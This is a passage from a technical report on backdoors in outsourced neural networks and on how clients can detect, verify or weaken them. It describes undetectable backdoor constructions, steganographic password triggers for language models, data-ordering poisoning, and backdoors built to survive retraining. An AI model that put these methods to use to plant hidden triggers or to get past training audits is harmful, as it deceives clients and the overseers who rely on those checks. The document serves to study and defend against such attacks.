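Bogdanov and colleagues also give a simple test that does slightly better than guessing. The client squares every entry of the first layer and adds up the squares. The total averages 1,000,000 for an honest matrix of this size and about 999,900 for a malicious one, because each row of the malicious matrix has lost almost all of its component along z. The standard deviation is about 1,400 in both cases. If the client flags every matrix with a total below 999,950, it will catch about 51.4% of malicious models and wrongly flag 48.6% of honest ones, an advantage of 0.03. The client would need to average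 the totals of around 800 models from the same provider to see the difference clearly.

The advantage of 0.03 shrinks only slowly as the network grows, so it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. The test is still almost useless to a client with only one model to judge.

### What the provider can do with it

The backdoor lets its holder find pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs. Its strength is the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest difference between any input and its triggered version. A strength above 1 means that the key gives the provider something that other people cannot get. If standard lattice assumptions hold, the strength is at least about

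2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)),

again leaving out constants and smaller factors. Here β measures how unevenly the later layers treat distances, as the ratio of the most they can stretch one to the least.

With n = 10,000 and m = 100, 2^(n/m) is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ and √(nm) is 1,000, so the strength is about 1.3 × 10²⁷ divided by β. Each leaky ReLU can multiply β by 100. Five of them could raise β to 10¹⁰, which would still leave a strength of about 10¹⁷.

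These figures assume that the computer keeps as many digits as the calculation needs. Networks commonly use 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. At that precision, rounding errors would be far larger than 10⁻²⁸, so the provider's real advantage would be much smaller.

Even a very strong backdoor of this kind would not make the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit. Adding z to a photograph of a stop sign leaves the output almost unchanged, so the model still classifies it as a stop sign. Changing each pixel value by 1 is also invisible to a person, and an honestly trained model should give the same output. The provider can make the change visible by multiplying z by a larger whole number, but the result is still a stop sign, covered in random noise.

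The danger is greater for a system that compares outputs, such as one that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Bogdanov and colleagues warn of false positives and false negatives in sensitive systems. They also suggest a benign use, in which a developer proves it trained a model by revealing a pattern nobody else could have found.

### The Fashion-MNIST demonstration

Bogdanov and colleagues tested the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Their first layer reduced each picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers. They trained an embedding model, which turns each picture into a list of numbers so that similar items get similar lists. A classifier would have broken the condition on the later layers, because reducing many numbers to ten class scores makes some different inputs indistinguishable.

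A linear classifier using the embeddings was right on about 89% of test images, compared with at most 84% for one using the pixels directly. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% when the researchers made the pictures greyer so that adding the pattern would not push any pixel out of range. In their example, the embedding of an ankle boot was much closer to that of the same boot with the pattern added than to that of another ankle boot.

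This shows that a network can meet the conditions and still learn a simple task, but it does not confirm the theorem's guarantees at this size. With n = 784 and m = 256, √(m/n) is 0.57, so the distance bound excludes very little. The strength formula gives about 0.02 even before dividing by β, far below the level of 1 at which the key becomes useful. Bogdanov and colleagues did not estimate the actual distance between the honest and backdoored models.

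Separate tests of the strength used single random matrices with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted pattern gave an output of length 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best of three search algorithms got no lower than 0.03, more than 100 million times larger. A fourth algorithm, a standard method for finding short lattice vectors, recovered the planted pattern in matrices with up to 50 inputs when the provider had made the products too small.

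The matrices in that comparison contained a much stronger backdoor than the theorem allows at their size, so the statistical guarantee does not cover them. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient tests would still fail to detect such backdoors, but they leave the question open.

### How far the results reach

None of these proofs applies to the traffic-sign classifier. Training changes all of its layers, including the first, and its final layer reduces many features to 43 scores. The classifier also lacks the cosines used in the random Fourier model.

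The proofs depend on the frozen random layer. Choudhary and colleagues point out that a clean model has a natural definition when its weights come from a known random distribution, but not when they are trained. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their random-feature backdoors would survive any further gradient descent, and suggest looking for versions that do.

The results also don't cover the other random numbers in an ordinary training run, such as those that set the order of the images. This gap in the theory is not evidence that those numbers are safe.

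The client fixes the architecture, so it decides whether the model includes a frozen random layer. If it wants one, it can sample the layer's weights itself with almost no computation, since even a 100 by 10,000 matrix needs only a million random numbers.

### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gives a backdoor construction that covers ordinary trained networks, but only after the provider has obfuscated them. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its behaviour stays the same but its workings become unreadable. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

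In this scheme, even an honest provider obfuscates its model, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. The provider converts the trained network into a logic circuit, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. A malicious provider follows the same steps but adds its backdoor just before the obfuscation.

The backdoor circuit checks the least significant bits of the input, which hardly affect its meaning. One group of these bits has to contain a secret password, and another has to contain a valid digital signature of the rest of the input. A pseudorandom generator is a function that expands a short random string into a longer one that looks random. The circuit stores the generator's output for the password, rather than the password itself, and checks whether the first group of bits produces the same output.

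No efficient test can distinguish the stored string, which came from the generator, from a truly random one. A truly random string would almost certainly match no password. With 128-bit passwords and 256-bit outputs, the chance of a match is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. A circuit whose string matches no password would never activate its backdoor and would behave exactly like the honest circuit, so the obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The real backdoored circuit is therefore also indistinguishable from the honest one. The signature prevents anyone who sees a triggered input from making others, a protection the random Fourier backdoor lacks.

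Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models. They use steganography, which conceals a message inside ordinary-looking text, to hide the password and signature in the wording of a prompt.

Goldwasser and colleagues had considered obfuscation but thought its guarantees were too weak to give white-box undetectability. Kalavasis and colleagues get around this by changing the comparison, so that the client has to tell an obfuscated model with a backdoor from one without. But an obfuscated network looks nothing like an ordinary trained one, and its layers would not fit the architecture that the traffic-sign client ordered.

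Bogdanov and colleagues say the known forms of indistinguishability obfuscation are far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical and suggest trying faster, heuristic ways of scrambling a model, but those would come without the proof. A client can avoid the issue by refusing obfuscated models, although a provider that wants to protect its trade secrets may not agree.

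## Checking the training run instead of the finished model

The proofs of undetectability limit what a client can learn from a finished model, but not what it can learn by checking the training run. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the agreed steps from the agreed starting parameters and determine whether they lead to the parameters the provider returned.

If the client fixes everything that goes into the calculation, and the arithmetic is reproducible, only one set of values for the 1.5 million parameters is correct. This gives the traffic-sign client a reference to compare the delivered model with, which it didn't have when it could check only the finished model. Triggered images, an extra loss term or an edit after the last step would all change the parameters, even if the model looked normal.

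### What the client has to fix

The reference exists only if the provider has no choices left that affect the result.

| Item | What the client fixes | What the provider could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Every image and label | Add triggered images |
| Data order | Which images form each mini-batch | Imitate poisoned batches with clean ones |
| Code | Architecture, loss, update rule, library versions | Add a loss term |
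| Settings | Learning rate, number of steps, numerical precision | Stop early, or pick settings that suit a backdoor |
| Initial weights | The numbers themselves | Start from a backdoored network |
| Random numbers | The seed and the program that expands it | Hide a pattern in a frozen random layer |

Data order is easy to overlook because instructions often say only to shuffle the images. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by choosing the order of clean, correctly labelled images.

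Their attack works because a training step depends only on the gradient of the whole batch, and very different batches can have similar gradients. The attacker prepares a batch X̂ of triggered images with the wrong labels and computes its gradient, but does not train on it. It then draws 300 random batches of clean images and picks the batch X with the smallest value of

‖∇L(X̂) − ∇L(X)‖².

Training on X moves the parameters in roughly the same direction as training on the poisoned batch would. An auditor who inspected every image the program loaded would find nothing wrong.

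A flag-like trigger covering the whole picture worked 91% of the time with batches of 32 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 99.7% for ordinary poisoning. Clean accuracy was 78.5%, about one point below normal training. The success rate had a standard deviation of 13 points across target classes, and it averaged 69% with batches of 128. A trigger of nine white lines, which covered less of the picture, worked 34% of the time. Both triggers were conspicuous, so the attack is weaker than ordinary poisoning, but a provider could use it if the client audited only the images.

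Shumailov and colleagues describe their backdoor attack as reordering the training data, but it also chooses which images to use, so some can repeat and others may never appear. When they only rearranged whole batches, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 11 to 12 points, which an acceptance test would catch.

The traffic-sign client can close this gap by listing the images in every batch. The list would take about 2 megabytes for 25 passes over 39,000 images. A seed for an agreed shuffling program would be shorter.

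The random numbers need the same care, because a provider that chooses them can backdoor some models while following every other instruction. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies:

1. The client supplies the random numbers along with the data.
2. The provider proves that it sampled them correctly.
3. Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together using a coin-flipping protocol.

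In a simple coin-flipping protocol, each server picks a random string and publishes a commitment, which fixes the string without revealing it. The servers then reveal their strings and combine them. If at least one string is truly random and stays secret until all the servers have committed, the combined string is random too.

The easiest remedy for the traffic-sign client is to supply the numbers itself. But a client who picks the numbers could plant its own backdoor, so the other remedies are more useful if third parties also have to trust the model.

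### Replicated training step by step

Repeating the whole run at a second provider would double the computation. Two honest providers might also return slightly different parameters because their hardware or random numbers differ. Jia and colleagues therefore repeat only some stretches of training and compare the results statistically. Their method uses n providers and assumes at least a share r of them is honest. One main provider carries out the whole run.

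1. The client divides the run into stretches of k steps. The main provider returns the current parameters after each stretch.
2. The client picks m stretches at random. For each one, it sends the starting parameters and the same instructions to the other n − 1 providers.
3. It measures the distance between every pair of the n returned models.
4. It sorts the distances and finds the tightest cluster, which is the group of rn(rn − 1)/2 consecutive values with the smallest variance. This is the number of pairs that rn honest providers would form.
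5. It looks among the main provider's distances to the others for rn − 1 values that match the cluster, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test measures how likely it is that two sets of numbers come from the same distribution. If the p-value is below 0.01, the client concludes that the main provider tampered with the stretch.

The last step of the printed pseudocode is reversed, so it classifies the provider as benign when the p-value is below 0.01. The paper's text and results use the rule given here.

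The method looks for a tight cluster because honest models differ from each other only by chance. Models with different backdoors differ from the honest ones and from each other. With 16 providers, half of them honest, 28 of the 120 pairs are between honest providers. If the main provider is honest, seven of its 15 distances should belong to the cluster.

Comparing parameters is a poor way to measure the distance between models. If a provider lowers the learning rate, which also hid backdoors from Neural Cleanse, the model's parameters stay close to their starting point even though it behaves differently. Jia and colleagues prefer Zest, which compares behaviour. Zest hides random parts of some reference images, records how each model's answers change, and estimates how much each part contributes to the answer. Two models are close if they rely on the same parts of the same images.

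The main experiments used eight honest providers and eight malicious ones, each with a different attack. Three used BadNets patches, and one each used the WaNet warp, Adaptive Blend and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours in the image. Two used versions of the Wasserstein attack, in which a second network designs the trigger. Each stretch lasted five passes over the data. Across 15 runs with different settings and datasets, including the German traffic signs, the test classified 239 of 240 providers correctly, or 99.6%.

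The test caught all 120 malicious providers, and its only error was a false alarm about an honest one, so the abstract is wrong to present 99.6% as the share of malicious providers identified. The distinguishing advantage was about 0.99, but the 120 trials with malicious providers were not independent, because the same eight attacks recurred across runs.

Providers that know about Zest can try to evade it. Jia and colleagues had malicious providers train a clean copy of the model and train the backdoored one to give the same answers on partly hidden images. This narrowed the gap between the clean and backdoored models but did not close it, even when the providers knew the exact reference images.

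A bigger weakness is that Zest is still a black-box test that only queries the models. If a backdoor changed the output only for inputs with a valid digital signature, the tampered model would be as close to the honest ones as they are to each other. The client's fixed architecture rules out the known version of that attack. Jia and colleagues still overstate their case when they argue that every backdoor, by definition, alters the model's global behaviour. They did not test handcrafted parameter edits or the data-ordering attack, though they expect their method to catch the latter.

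The method also depends on the client's settings. When the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold, honestly trained models differed so much that they no longer formed a cluster. The method correctly judged all five providers in a test on a language model that sorts news articles. But Zest, the distance it uses, works only for classifiers, so the method would need a different distance for models that write text.

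### What replication costs

Repeating m stretches at n − 1 additional providers adds m(n − 1) stretches of training. Suppose the run has 45 stretches, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and the client has two additional providers each repeat the same nine. This adds 18 stretches, or 40% more training.

If the main provider tampers with one stretch, the client has a 9/45 = 20% chance of picking it. If it tampers with five, the chance of picking at least one is

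1 − (36/45 × 35/44 × 34/43 × 33/42 × 32/41) ≈ 69%.

These are the chances of repeating a tampered stretch, not of recognising the tampering. The 99.6% result does not apply to this plan, because the statistical test needs about six honest providers to stay above 95% accuracy. With two honest providers and one dishonest one, only one of the three distances is between honest models, so there is no cluster to find.

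Eight providers, six of them honest, would be enough for the test, but repeating nine stretches would then increase the amount of training by 140%. Alternatively, the client can send each job five times to each of three providers, which increases it by 280%, not counting the work of comparing the models. Jia and colleagues correctly identified the one dishonest provider out of three in an experiment of this kind.

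Later honest training may erase a backdoor planted early in the run, so the final stretch is the most dangerous. The method relies partly on the main provider not knowing how many stretches remain, but it could guess from the usual length of such jobs or from a falling learning rate. The client can guard against this by always repeating the final stretch, along with a random selection of the others.

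The method assumes that malicious providers do not work together. If several return the same backdoored model, the distances between their models are close to zero and form a separate, tight cluster. In the experiment with three providers, the honest ones still stood out because they had trained ten of the 15 models. Jia and colleagues warn that the method could give many wrong verdicts if colluding providers are at least as numerous as honest ones. Replication also can't reveal a fault that all the providers share, such as malicious code in a library that the client told them to use.

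### Making two runs match exactly

A client could instead require the repeated results to match bit for bit. One honest repetition would then expose any change, even one that never affected the test images.

Hardware makes this difficult because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, and the small differences grow during training.

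In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh have the provider calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's results to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences between processors. Two processors can still compute values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the provider logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and an auditor who repeats the run copies those choices.

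This method gave identical parameters on three types of Nvidia processor, both for an image network trained from scratch and for a fine-tuned language model. The compressed logs for the image network took at least 91 megabytes per step, so a run of 10,000 steps would fill about 0.9 terabytes.

A dishonest provider could falsify the log to steer the result. Srivastava and colleagues think the log gives the provider too little freedom to plant a particular backdoor, because the auditor had to copy only about 20 to 25 rounding choices from it per step. But that adds up to more than 200,000 choices over 10,000 steps, and they leave open whether that would be enough. Coarser rounding may avoid the problem, since the auditor needed no corrections at their 27-bit setting, though training took longer.

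Exact matching also produces evidence against a cheating provider. At regular intervals during training, the provider stores a cryptographic hash of the parameters, a checksum that nobody can feasibly match with different parameters. If the auditor's final hash differs from the provider's, the two compare earlier hashes, halving the search range each time. For 10,000 steps, they need about 14 comparisons to find the point where the runs diverged, and a judge then has to repeat only that part of the training. The provider has to cooperate, so the contract should treat a refusal as a failed audit.

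*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar search when several providers return different models. The protocol finds the first training step on which the providers disagree, then the first operation within that step on which they disagree. The client recomputes only that operation. It gets the correct model if at least one provider is honest, a much weaker requirement than six. If all the providers return the same wrong model, there is no disagreement to resolve. Arun and colleagues note that the providers should be unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, as they might if they all used the same data centre.

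The software makes every processor add numbers in the same order, so it needs no rounding logs. Training a 1-billion-parameter language model this way took 67% longer on a large graphics processor, so two providers would together use about 3.3 times as much computing time as one ordinary run. A smaller language model took about four times as long to train as usual, because fixing the order wastes more of the processor's capacity when the calculations are small. The software also requires each provider to train on a single graphics processor, which rules out the largest jobs.

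For the traffic-sign job, the client can act as the honest second party itself. If a whole run takes two hours, running nine of its 45 stretches takes about 24 minutes, not counting the slowdown from reproducible arithmetic. This may be the best option for a client that can run short calculations but not whole training runs.

### Training records and the attacks on them

Proof-of-learning, an approach from 2021, takes less computation. The provider saves the parameters at intervals during training, along with the data it used. A verifier repeats the training between some of the saved points, usually where the parameters changed most, and checks that the results are close to the recorded ones.

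The verifier has to accept small differences caused by hardware, and attackers can exploit this tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers forged convincing records or found cases where verification failed. Each saved copy of the parameters of their 117-million-parameter language model also takes up 2.78 gigabytes, more than 140 times the size of their own log for one step.

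A later scheme checks whether each saved model has temporarily memorised the data that the provider says it has just used. It resists several known forgeries, but models do not always memorise data this way. Arun and colleagues conclude that such records may be suitable only for low-value jobs. They are promoting a competing method, but the published attacks support their caution. These records are best treated as a way to catch careless providers.

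### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. The provider first commits to the data and parameters, then proves that each training step follows from the one before. Cheating would require breaking the cryptography, so the client does not have to trust any hardware or find an honest second provider.

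Producing the proofs is slow. Kaizen, a system from 2024, can prove the training of a simplified image network with 10 million parameters. Srivastava and colleagues report that it took 22 minutes to prove one step with 16 images, while *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15 minutes. At those rates, proving 10,000 steps would take 104 to 153 days.

Newer systems can handle much larger models by covering only LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that VeriLoRA needs 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. When Xia and colleagues ran the system, checking a proof took 14% to 31% as long as producing it. These figures imply that checking a step takes at least 140 times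 as long as running it, so a client that has suitable hardware and is allowed to see the weights would be better off repeating the step.

Another system, described in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove a step, so 10,000 steps would take about two to four days. It combines the proofs into a single proof for the whole run, which a laptop can check in about 0.2 seconds. That makes it much more practical for a client with little computing power, although the provider's bill would still include the cost of producing the proofs.

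The name "proof of training" can be misleading. In the October 2026 system from Liang and colleagues, the provider commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test data, and the provider proves the model's score on that data. The proof does not cover the gradients or parameter updates. The system stops a provider from swapping models or adapting one to the test, but a backdoored model can pass unless the auditor's data contains the trigger. A client that already holds the weights learns almost nothing more from the proof than from an ordinary accuracy test.

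### Trusted hardware and sampled audits

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. It can sign a statement identifying the program it is running, so the client can check that the program is the agreed one before sending any data. Training inside such an environment is far faster than producing zero-knowledge proofs, but the client has to trust the chip's maker. Srivastava and colleagues point out that clients lose all protection if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one processor.

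The other limit is memory. The traffic-sign network's parameters take up only about 6 megabytes, but training a large language model needs many processors, not all of which have a protected mode. In March 2026, Jin and colleagues proposed AFTune, which trains on ordinary hardware and uses the protected environment only for checks afterwards.

AFTune divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few steps. The provider saves the values that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the client as training proceeds, so it can't rewrite the record later. After training, the client picks some blocks, and the protected environment recomputes them and compares the results with the saved values. The client learns whether they match but never sees the weights, so the method suits proprietary models.

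If the provider poisons a batch and then processes it correctly, the middle layers will pass the check. The altered data can be detected only where the images enter the network or the labels enter the loss, so a client worried about poisoning should choose more blocks to check from those two places. AFTune also accepts small numerical differences, as proof-of-learning does, and a client should ask how much an attacker could achieve within that tolerance.

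Checking a sample of steps can be more effective when many trainers share a run. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 trainers, half of them malicious, who took turns performing single training steps. The owner checked 10% of the steps, rejected any tampering it found, and made the offender less likely to be chosen again. Honest steps also gradually weakened the backdoor.

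On CIFAR-10, the trigger's success rate after 10,000 steps was 99.5% without checks and 7.2% with them, while clean accuracy stayed at about 80%. Each time the owner caught a trainer cheating, it cut that trainer's selection weight by 20%. With a checker that detects 90% of tampered steps, a trainer that cheats 100 times gets caught about nine times, which reduces its weight to about 13% of the original.

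Seddik and colleagues simulated the checker and assumed the 90% rate based on the PoTS protocol. Their defence also requires that attackers do not know when training will end, since otherwise they could save their tampering for the last steps. It offers little to a client whose only provider is malicious, because there would be no honest trainers to dilute the backdoor.

| Method | What a pass shows | Extra computing | Largest model in the tests |
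|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated stretches (Jia and colleagues) | Sampled updates resemble honest ones | 140% for nine of 45 stretches with eight providers | VGG-19, about 140 million parameters |
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | The auditor obtained the same parameters | 20–40% for the provider, plus the auditor's run | 117 million |
| Fixed order of additions (Arun and colleagues) | The result is correct if one provider is honest | 67–126% per provider on the larger models, plus the duplicate run | 8 billion, LoRA only |
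| Zero-knowledge proof of each step (VeriLoRA) | Every proved step followed the instructions | About 1,000 times the original step | 13 billion, LoRA only |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score (Liang and colleagues) | The committed model reached that score | 131 seconds for the main operations on one test text | 13 billion |
| Sampled blocks (Jin and colleagues) | The sampled blocks followed the instructions | "Modest", plus the audit | Several large language models |
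| Sparse audits (Seddik and colleagues) | Sampled steps passed an imperfect check | 2.8% in simulation | ResNet-18, about 11 million |

### When the provider also chooses the method

All these methods check that the provider followed the instructions. If the instructions lead to a backdoor, an honest run will produce it. If the traffic-sign client had unknowingly bought poisoned photographs, for example, every honest provider would reproduce the seller's backdoor, and their results would agree.

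The same problem arises when a client without expertise orders "a good traffic-sign classifier" and lets the provider decide how to train it. The provider could recommend starting from a network that already has a backdoor, add photographs from its own collection, or include a malicious loss term that looks like regularisation. It could then follow its own plan and pass every check. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that verified training covers only providers that supply computing power, and they leave providers that also supply expertise to future work.

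The client can reduce the risk by using a published method, drawing fresh starting weights and asking an independent expert to review the plan. If the provider insists on keeping its data secret, a system such as ZkAudit may help. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the provider commits to its dataset and model and proves that training on that dataset produced the model. Auditors can then request the result of any function they choose, which could include a test for poisoned images. However, they have to know what to test for, and a carefully designed poison can evade the usual tests.

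Fine-tuning a proprietary model falls between these cases, because the client chooses the data and settings but cannot inspect the base model. AFTune treats the provider's published hash of that base model as a trusted starting point. An audit can therefore provide evidence that fine-tuning did not add a backdoor, but it can't show that the base model didn't already have one.

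## Weakening a backdoor without finding it

A client can try to weaken a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. The client can train the model further, remove parts of it, add noise to it, or use it differently.

The traffic-sign client can use its 12,630 test images to measure how much a repair lowers clean accuracy. None of them carries the trigger, however, so the client can't tell from them whether the repair weakened the backdoor. If the model starts at 99% and the client needs 98%, it can accept a drop of one percentage point, but it has to do so without knowing whether the repair worked.

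### Further training on trusted data

The client can fine-tune the delivered model on images and labels it trusts. Training on these images doesn't reinforce the network's response to the trigger, so the response may fade as the parameters change. For the traffic-sign network, one pass over the 39,000 images would take about five minutes on hardware that needs two hours for the full training run. Clean accuracy should barely fall with that much data. A client with only a few hundred trusted images risks a larger drop, because the network may memorise them.

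Retraining has had mixed results against backdoors planted by poisoning. In *BadNets*, the backdoor partly survived even when the user retrained the last three layers from scratch. Backdoors made by editing parameters can also survive fine-tuning. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned models that contained their Sparse PCA-based edit and found that attack success fell inconsistently across networks and datasets, so they call fine-tuning unreliable as a standalone defence. A client that has only one model and doesn't know the trigger cannot tell whether its own repair worked.

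Training on clean images can fail to remove a backdoor partly because gradient descent changes a parameter only if the change would affect the loss on those images. Suppose a ReLU neuron detects the trigger and receives a clearly negative input for every clean image, so it outputs zero. A small change to its incoming weights leaves the output at zero, and its outgoing weights only multiply that zero. The gradient for all these weights is therefore zero, so training on clean images does not change them.

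In the random Fourier model, retraining the output weights is useless for a different reason: the trigger flips the answer whatever those weights are.

### Backdoors that survive gradient descent

The backdoor based on digital signatures can survive further training the same way the idle neuron does. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the part of the network that checks signatures gives the same negative result for every input without a valid signature. If that part ends in a ReLU or a step function, its weights have zero gradient. To change them, the client would need a training image with a valid signature, and it cannot forge one.

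They also prove that a provider can rewrite any network so that gradient descent has no effect on it at all. The proof uses neurons that output either 0 or 1:

1. Place three copies of the network side by side and give them the same input.
2. Add a final neuron that adds up their answers and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1.5.

The final neuron takes a majority vote. Changing one weight in one copy can change only that copy's answer, and the other two outvote it. The final neuron's own settings can also change somewhat without affecting the result. The copies always agree, so their total is either 0 or 3, and any threshold between those values gives the same output. Since none of these changes to a single parameter alters the output, every entry of the gradient is zero for any loss that depends only on the outputs.

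A client could easily spot this construction. The new network is about three times as large and has an extra layer, so it would not fit the traffic-sign client's architecture. A gradient of exactly zero on every image would also be suspicious. Networks made of step functions have a zero gradient almost everywhere anyway, which is why trainers rarely use them. The proof therefore has little bearing on ordinary classifiers with continuous scores.

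The signature checker is harder to notice during fine-tuning because the rest of the network trains normally. A penalty on large weights would still shrink the checker's weights, since the penalty has its own gradient, but it would also shrink useful weights.

### Pruning, clipping and noise

Pruning can remove the idle neurons that further training leaves unchanged. Eggen and colleagues describe fine-pruning, which deletes weights that are inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes the model to recover its performance. It assumes that the backdoor is concentrated in those weights. This is plausible for simple poisoning, since *BadNets* found neurons that responded only to the trigger.

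Clean accuracy tends to fall as the client prunes more neurons, because a neuron that stays idle on a sample of clean images may still matter for rare ones, such as overexposed signs. A provider that controls the loss or edits the parameters can defeat pruning by making the backdoor use neurons that the normal task also needs.

Clipping forces every parameter into a fixed range. It should weaken crude edits that leave a few very large weights, but it also makes the model less accurate if normally trained weights lie outside the range. The new weights in the handcrafted backdoors described under "Editing the parameters directly" were within each layer's existing range, so clipping to that range would not change them.

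The client can also add a small random number to every weight, hoping the backdoor depends on more exact values than the normal task does. More noise does more damage to both.

Eggen and colleagues tried fine-pruning, clipping and noise on their latent-direction edit, and none neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. This fits the way the edit works, which is by strengthening a direction the network already uses to distinguish two classes. Enough noise to hide that direction would also make the classes harder to distinguish. Even undoing the edit completely would not make the model safe, because the triggers often worked on unedited networks too.

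Adding noise would probably not work well against the Sparse PCA-based edit either. To match the trigger's effect on the ResNet-18 models' scores, the client's noise would need a standard deviation roughly 100 times that of the attacker's noise. It would then move the scores of clean images about 100 times as far as the attacker's noise did, which could easily scramble those scores.

### Alternative triggers

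A client who does learn the trigger, perhaps by reconstructing it or after an accident, can fine-tune the model on correctly labelled images that carry it, as the defender in *CLIP-Inspector* did. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that this repair can leave other triggers working.

The researchers planted backdoors with four kinds of trigger, then compared each model's average internal features for images with and without the trigger. The difference gives a "backdoor direction". In one CIFAR-10 model, they moved the features of clean images along this direction without changing the images. When the features had moved 60% as far as the real trigger would move them, the average probability of the target class had risen from 7% to about 90%.

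Abad and colleagues then searched for new pixel changes that raised the target score and pushed the features in that direction. Each pixel value could change by up to 12.5% of the brightness range. They tested the new triggers on CIFAR-10 models after two published repairs. BAN fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes it to imitate the internal attention patterns of a clean network. The table gives success rates in per cent, and chance is about 10%.

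| Repair | Original trigger | New triggers |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 8–21 | 74–87 |
| NAD | 7–10 | 63–85 |

Fine-tuning on the known trigger gave similar results. It reduced most original triggers to about chance, but new triggers often still worked, including some that the researchers had made before the repair. An attacker may therefore not need to see the repaired model to make a trigger that works on it. Fine-tuning on the new triggers instead left attack success rates above 95% for three of the four kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10.

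It is less certain that these are triggers for the old backdoor. The search computes a separate pattern for each image, as an ordinary adversarial attack does. On unrepaired ResNet-18 models, a standard targeted attack that ignored the backdoor direction did at least as well in all 12 comparisons with the same limit on pixel changes. Clean models have adversarial examples too, so the fairest comparison would be to run the same guided search on them. But the main experiments tested clean models only with the original trigger patterns, which worked at about chance.

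The results show that a low success rate for one known trigger is poor evidence that a repaired model is safe. They give weaker support to the claim that the remaining vulnerability is the original backdoor. For the traffic-sign client, an attack that needs a separate digital pattern for every image is also less practical than one sticker that works on any sign.

### Averaging over noisy copies of an input

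The client can also leave the parameters alone and change how it uses the model. In input smoothing, it makes many copies of each input, adds different random noise to each copy, runs the model on all of them and averages the outputs. The noise may disable a trigger that depends on exact pixel values.

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse smoothing for a model h that outputs one number between −1 and 1, such as a score for "stop sign". Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each input number. For any two inputs x and x′, the averaged model h̃ satisfies

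|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and e√2 is about 3.84. The bound holds however maliciously the provider chose h. If σ is much larger than the distance, the noisy copies of x and x′ come from almost the same distribution, so their averages have to be close.

More noise gives more protection but lowers accuracy. If the inputs are spread evenly over a region and the true answer changes by at most L per unit of distance, the average error rises by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of values in each input. The client can instead measure the averaged model's accuracy directly on its own test images.

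Suppose the yellow square covers 6 by 6 pixels and changes each of their 108 colour values by half the brightness range. The distance between the plain and triggered images is then 0.5 × √108, or about 5.2. σ has to be about 20 times the brightness range to guarantee that the square moves the output by at most 1. The bound is not tight, but even a fifth of that noise would hide the sign, so the guarantee is useful only against much smaller changes.

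The client therefore needs to know a limit on the trigger's size before it chooses σ. A provider that knows σ can use a larger trigger. It can also encode a digital signature with error correction, so that the network can still decode the signature despite the noise. Smoothing also takes extra computation. By a standard bound, the client needs about 1,060 noisy copies of each image to be 99% sure that the average is within 0.1 of its true value.

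*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to defeat smoothing, in which the provider corrupts the model's answers for every input close to one it cares about. In the paper's example, a tax authority outsources a fraud detector, and the provider builds in a secret list of people whose returns always pass. Averaging the model's answers over inputs near one of those returns still gives the provider's chosen answer, and the corruption barely changes accuracy over the whole population.

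### Removing a backdoor by asking elsewhere

*Oblivious Defense* proposes querying the model at points that individually look like random ordinary inputs. An accurate model has to answer most of them correctly, wherever the provider has hidden its errors. The client then works out the answer it wants from the model's responses.

The idea comes from research in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits, but is wrong for a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 45, the client picks a random number, say 80, and asks for 37 + 80, which gives 17, and 45 − 80, which gives 65. It then asks for 17 + 65 and gets 82. There is about a 61% chance that all three answers are right, so if the client repeats this with many random numbers and takes the majority result, it almost always gets the correct sum.

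This version works only if the errors are scattered at random, but a malicious provider could corrupt every sum that includes 37. For tasks with a known structure, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore construct methods that tolerate errors wherever the provider puts them.

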